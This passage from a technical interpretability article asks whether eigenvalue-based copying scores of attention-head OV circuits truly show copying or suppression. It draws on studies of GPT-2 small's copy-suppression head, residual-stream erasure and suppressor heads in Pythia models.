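The paper reports that the behavioural score "correlates well" with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models. This is evidence that heads like the counterexamples are uncommon in these models, because such heads would make the two scores disagree. But these are also the models where agreement is most likely. A first-layer head in such a model writes a weighted sum of the columns of $M$, apart from normalisation, so both scores summarise the same matrix. The correlation doesn't show that the scores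 would also agree in models with MLPs, where the paper describes eigenvalue analysis as much more complicated.

In the paper's 13-billion-parameter model, heads that all repeat random sequences have widely different behavioural scores. A head that copies text literally scored 0.89, one that matches abstract patterns scored 0.69, and one that helps to translate between English, French and German scored 0.20. The translation head attends to the corresponding word in the other language but doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further. If so, its score is low partly because its output affects the logits indirectly.

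Behavioural scores also depend on the test text. The marker that normally opens a text was left out of the copying test sequences by mistake, and some heads that worked as expected on real text scored unusually low without it. An eigenvalue score avoids this problem because it uses no text.

### Copying a property instead of a token

In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that carry gender, number or tense from nearby words. For these heads, the word "copy" can mislead even when the eigenvalues are correct.

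For the four tokens "king", "he", "queen" and "she", the vector $g = (1, 3, -1, -3)$ can represent gender, with the pronouns marked more strongly than the nouns. A head with the circuit $gg^\top$ reads gender and writes it back. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 20, so it scores 1, and every diagonal entry is positive. The matrix is symmetric, so neither check for non-normality would flag it. But attending to "king" raises the logit of "king" by 1 and that of "he" by 3, so the head helps the model choose a pronoun and does little to repeat the noun.

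A claim that such a head repeats names or phrases would need the top-output test, which this one fails for both nouns.

The score doesn't reliably detect this kind of copying either. Suppose the head reads gender only from the nouns and writes it only to the pronouns. Attending to "king" still raises the logit of "he" and lowers that of "she", which is the useful effect. But no token affects its own logit and all the eigenvalues are zero, so the score is undefined. Another head that does almost the same job can get the maximum score.

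Recent work at Anthropic describes what heads copy in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to something a person can name. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting heads, with examples from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. A user can plot all the heads by measures such as an induction score, which is a head's average attention to the token that would come next if an earlier sequence repeated. The article also describes measures based on the strongest attention weights and on the size of the output. None of the measures it describes uses the eigenvalues of the OV circuit.

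Luger and colleagues examine what a head writes by breaking its output into pairs of features, one present at the attended token and one that the head promotes. In one example, a head that seems to follow rhyme attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair links the feature for a line break to the feature for predicting a line break, so the OV circuit copies literally, even though the head's attention depends on matching sounds.

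Another head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, among other things. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit always copied content stored at the attended token. Such content can come from earlier layers, in which case a score calculated from token embeddings would not reflect it. In a third case, an earlier head attended from the word "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote features for Zambia at the position of "a". A later head attending to that position would read information about Zambia that the embedding of "a" doesn't contain.

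A single score can also cover several unrelated jobs. One head in the study links the two parts of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one to track the width of a line. Its outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters. A copying score for this head would not show which of the jobs, if any, involved copying.

### Heads that seldom act on what they attend to

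A high score also doesn't show how often a head copies in practice. Many heads have a resting position, a token they attend to when nothing in the text matches their query. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads without a match attend to the marker at the start of the text and do nothing. The value vectors at resting positions are small, so a head can attend strongly to these positions and still write very little.

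In Li's study of attention matrices, three induction heads in GPT-2 gave between 79% and 97% of their attention to the start marker on ordinary text. When Li ran models on repeated random sequences, induction heads gave 84–93% of their attention to the matching tokens in the second copy. The weights were the same in both conditions, so each head's copying score was too.

Suppose such a head would raise a token's logit by 4 if it gave that token all its attention. With 3% of its attention there, it adds 0.12, which increases the token's odds by about 13%. With 90%, it adds 3.6 and multiplies the odds by about 37.

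Elhage and colleagues therefore scaled each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, to show how large a vector the head moves from there. A more direct measure of copying multiplies the attention weight by the attended token's diagonal entry in $M$ and averages the result over real text. This gives the average amount that the head adds to the attended token's logit through the direct path. Unlike the copying score, it falls when the head writes less or is inactive most of the time.

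Even a large average would not show that the model needs the head, since other heads may do the same job. Testing that requires removing the head and measuring how much worse the model performs. Li tested whether summaries of attention matrices and query–key weights, based on eigenvalues or on measures designed for non-normal matrices, could predict which heads mattered most when removed. None did in any of the three models. The tests didn't include OV circuits, but they give little reason to expect that a copying score would do better.

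## Does a negative score show that a head suppresses?

The random baseline is symmetric, so a score well below zero is as strong evidence against chance as a score equally far above zero. A negative score of this size shows that the head tends to write the reverse of what it reads. Whether this counts as suppression depends on where the head attends and on what the residual stream already contains.

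Suppose an invented head multiplies every direction it reads by $-a$, where $a$ is positive, so its bare OV matrix scores −1. Let $x$ be the vector at the current position and $y$ the vector at an earlier one. If the head attends only to the earlier position, it changes $x$ to $x - ay$. When $y$ represents "John" and the unembedding reads names from the same directions, the logit of "John" falls, which is suppression. If the head attends only to its own position, the result is

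$$x - ax = (1 - a)\,x .$$

If $a = 1$, the head erases $x$ in those directions, leaving nothing for later layers to read, whereas if $a = 0.3$, it only shrinks $x$, which is useful if earlier layers made $x$ too large. The copying score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on attention and $a$ cancels out of it.

A head with a negative score can still raise the logit of a token it attends to. Reversing every sign in the two-token counterexample from the previous section gives a head that scores −1 but raises token 1's logit when it attends to token 1.

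### A head that suppresses copying

The best-studied suppressor is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). *Copy Suppression* illustrates its role with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The researchers first tested what the head writes, using only the weights. They computed its full OV circuit with the effective embedding and ranked each diagonal entry within its column. The diagonal entry was among the 10 lowest of the column's 50,257 entries for 84.70% of tokens, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. It was in the lowest 5% for 98.86% of tokens.

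Ranking within columns avoids two problems that affect the copying score. Adding the same amount to every logit in a column doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't matter whether the unembedding is centred. Rescaling the vector of an attended token doesn't change them either, so the division in layer normalisation has no effect.

The paper reports no eigenvalue score for L10H7, but the ranks make it fairly clear that the score is negative. An entry in the lowest 5% of its column is almost always below the column's mean. A centred unembedding makes that mean zero, so nearly all the diagonal entries should be negative, and so should the trace and the score. The ranks can't show how close the score is to −1, because that also depends on the eigenvalues' sizes and angles.

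Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". These words make up a large part of ordinary text, so the head would probably look less suppressive under a score that weighted tokens by frequency.

The researchers next checked real text, taking pairs of positions where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier token and measuring the head's direct effect on the logits. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed. This is close to the result from the weights, although a real residual vector contains more than one token's identity. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten but another token was suppressed more, usually a closely related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

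L10H7 acts on copying in particular because it tends to attend to tokens that the model is already predicting. To represent a token that the model is about to predict, the researchers used the token's unembedding vector as the input to the head's query, then compared it with the effective embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the same token.

Finally, the researchers deleted everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average change after this partial deletion, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the change after replacing the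 head's whole direct effect with its average, then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769 .$$

By this measure, copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect. Using the absolute change in loss instead gives 45%. The method also preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, though none matched L10H7, so the appropriate baseline for the 77% figure is above zero.

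### Erasing information from the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components delete information because the residual stream has limited room. A model has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, and whatever a component writes stays there unless another component removes it. A head could free room by reading a vector and writing its negative at the same position. The heads mentioned earlier, which have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token, would suit this role. Elhage and colleagues added that such heads might delete information only in some circumstances.

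Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found direct evidence of erasure in a four-layer model called GELU-4L. They tracked how much of one head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $r$ with the ratio

$$\frac{r \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it has gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads acted, and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to $b$. Together they typically removed about 91% of it.

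Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to $b$ by subtracting it from the input to the heads' value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. The heads therefore remove $b$ because they read it, as a negative eigenvalue in that direction would make them do.

Janiak and colleagues did not calculate eigenvalues, and the six heads' scores are hard to guess. If the heads contributed equally to the erasure and gave full attention to positions containing $b$, each would need an eigenvalue of only about −0.15 in that direction, ignoring normalisation. A head has dozens of other eigenvalues, so it could contribute to erasure and still have a positive score.

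Researchers can also mistake erasure for suppression when they measure a head's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". The effect appeared just as strong when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, because its output happened to line up with the unembedding vector for "bottom". Heads that erased this output would appear to suppress "bottom", although they would only be cancelling the earlier head's spurious contribution.

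### Subtraction as a step in a calculation

Bhargav and Gu's number-sequence model works on vectors, so it has no tokens to suppress. Each vector follows from the previous one by the rule $a_{n+1} = c\,a_n + d$, and the model has to work out the next vector from the earlier ones. The heads in its last layer have negative scores. Bhargav and Gu take this as confirmation that they are "negative copying heads", but the heads appear to be doing arithmetic.

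The first layer adds roughly 2.3 times the previous vector to the current one. For a single coordinate with $c = 1.5$ and $d = 0$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 2.25. At the second position, the first layer produces $1.5 + 2.3 = 3.8$, which is above the correct answer of 2.25. The last-layer heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. Removing about 41% of 3.8 would give the right answer. The heads' direct contribution points away from the correct vector, so it would look harmful to someone who didn't know that the estimate was too large.

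The attention patterns fit this account. In sequences that alternate in sign, similar vectors occur at every other position, and the last-layer heads attend in a matching checkerboard pattern. Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK matrices of five of these heads with random approximations to the identity, which make a head attend to vectors similar to the current one, and the model's accuracy didn't change. This experiment tests only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show whether the model needs them to subtract.

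The account can't be complete, because the first layer doesn't always overshoot. With $c = -1.5$ and $d = 0$, the sequence runs 1, −1.5, 2.25, and the first layer's estimate is $-1.5 + 2.3 = 0.8$, which is too small. When $d = 0$, the estimate is too large only for $c$ above about −1.1, but the training data included values of $c$ down to −2. Bhargav and Gu present their explanation as a conjecture.

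Even a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to may do so for a different reason from L10H7. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer models to sort lists of numbers. With their standard data, both heads copied, each covering its own ranges of numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, one head switched from copying to suppression late in training, and its OV circuit had a negative diagonal.

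This head made the model more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less confident. L10H7 also responds to predictions from earlier layers, but this head can't respond to the other head's prediction because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The OV diagonals of this head and L10H7 have the same sign, so the sign can't be used to detect either difference.

A head can also subtract when half of its nonzero OV eigenvalues are real and positive. One example is the head in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* that appears to subtract the wrong name.

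### Can the weights identify suppression heads?

Elhelo and Geva (2024) try to label heads from their weights without using eigenvalues in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They start with pairs of tokens that illustrate a relation, such as countries and their capitals. For the first token of each pair, they list the tokens whose logits the head's OV circuit raises most, and check whether the second token is on the list. To look for suppression, they first reverse the sign of the OV matrix. They count a head as performing a relation if the second token is listed for at least 15% of the pairs, a cut-off they chose partly by testing randomly initialised heads.

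If both tokens in each pair are the same, the suppression version is almost the same test that *Copy Suppression* applied to L10H7. It is stricter for GPT-2 and Pythia models, because the token must have the lowest logit rather than one of the ten lowest. It also uses the raw token embedding instead of the effective embedding.

Elhelo and Geva also compared their labels with what heads did on simple prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the name-copying scores computed from the weights correlated at 0.95 with the heads' outputs. In another test, removing the heads that scored highest for name copying cut accuracy on that task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads left it at 100%. These results are for heads that promote names, so they support the general method more than any particular suppression label.

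Other decompositions can lose the sign. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) factors the OV matrices of heads such as L10H7 into singular vectors and lists the tokens that match one set of these vectors. The list shows which tokens a head affects, but not whether the head raises or lowers their logits. If $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $-M = (-U)\Sigma V^\top$, so heads with OV matrices $M$ and $-M$ can have the same $V$ and produce the same list.

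*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead splits a head's weights into components and uses a model's behaviour on prompts to find the important ones. In head 10 of layer 11 of GPT-2 small, another suppressor, the components that most strongly promoted or suppressed the next name included ones for names and for female pronouns. A single score for this head would average over such components.

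### What evidence justifies the label?

Showing that a head suppresses requires three kinds of evidence beyond a negative score: where the head attends, its direct effect on the logits, and the effect of removing it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, collected all three for Pythia models. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They replaced each head's output with an average and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for "Mary" over "John". They examined that head's attention and direct effect only after selecting it.

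| Model | Head chosen | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name | Drop in preference after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The attention figures show that the heads read the repeated name from its earlier position, whereas a head that clears its own position would attend mainly to the current token. The negative direct effects show that the heads' output lowers that name's logit. The last column gives the drop in the logit difference between the two names, which confirms that the models rely on these heads. Other components also contribute, since the models still chose the correct name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases after the replacement.

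Dahiya and Blondin report no eigenvalue scores, but they tested the weights. Early in training, all three models preferred the repeated name. At that stage, the head that later became the suppressor in the 160M model gave that name less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into this early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same test closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

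This experiment moved the QK and OV weights together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what the head writes. Moving only $W_V$ and $W_O$ would isolate the part of the head that the copying score describes. Attention and output can develop at different times. A thousand steps after the 160M model's worst performance, the head's attention to the repeated name had reached 0.85, close to its final value, but its direct effect was only about a fifth of its final size.

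Removal experiments can underestimate a suppressor because other heads may compensate. In GPT-2 small, removing L10H7 leaves the copied token's logit higher, so the suppressor in layer 11 suppresses that token more strongly. Holding later layers fixed prevents this, but then the experiment measures only L10H7's direct effect. The choice of text matters too, because L10H7 acts mainly when earlier components are already predicting a word that appears earlier in the context. On other text, removing it could have little effect even though its OV circuit, and therefore its score, is the same.
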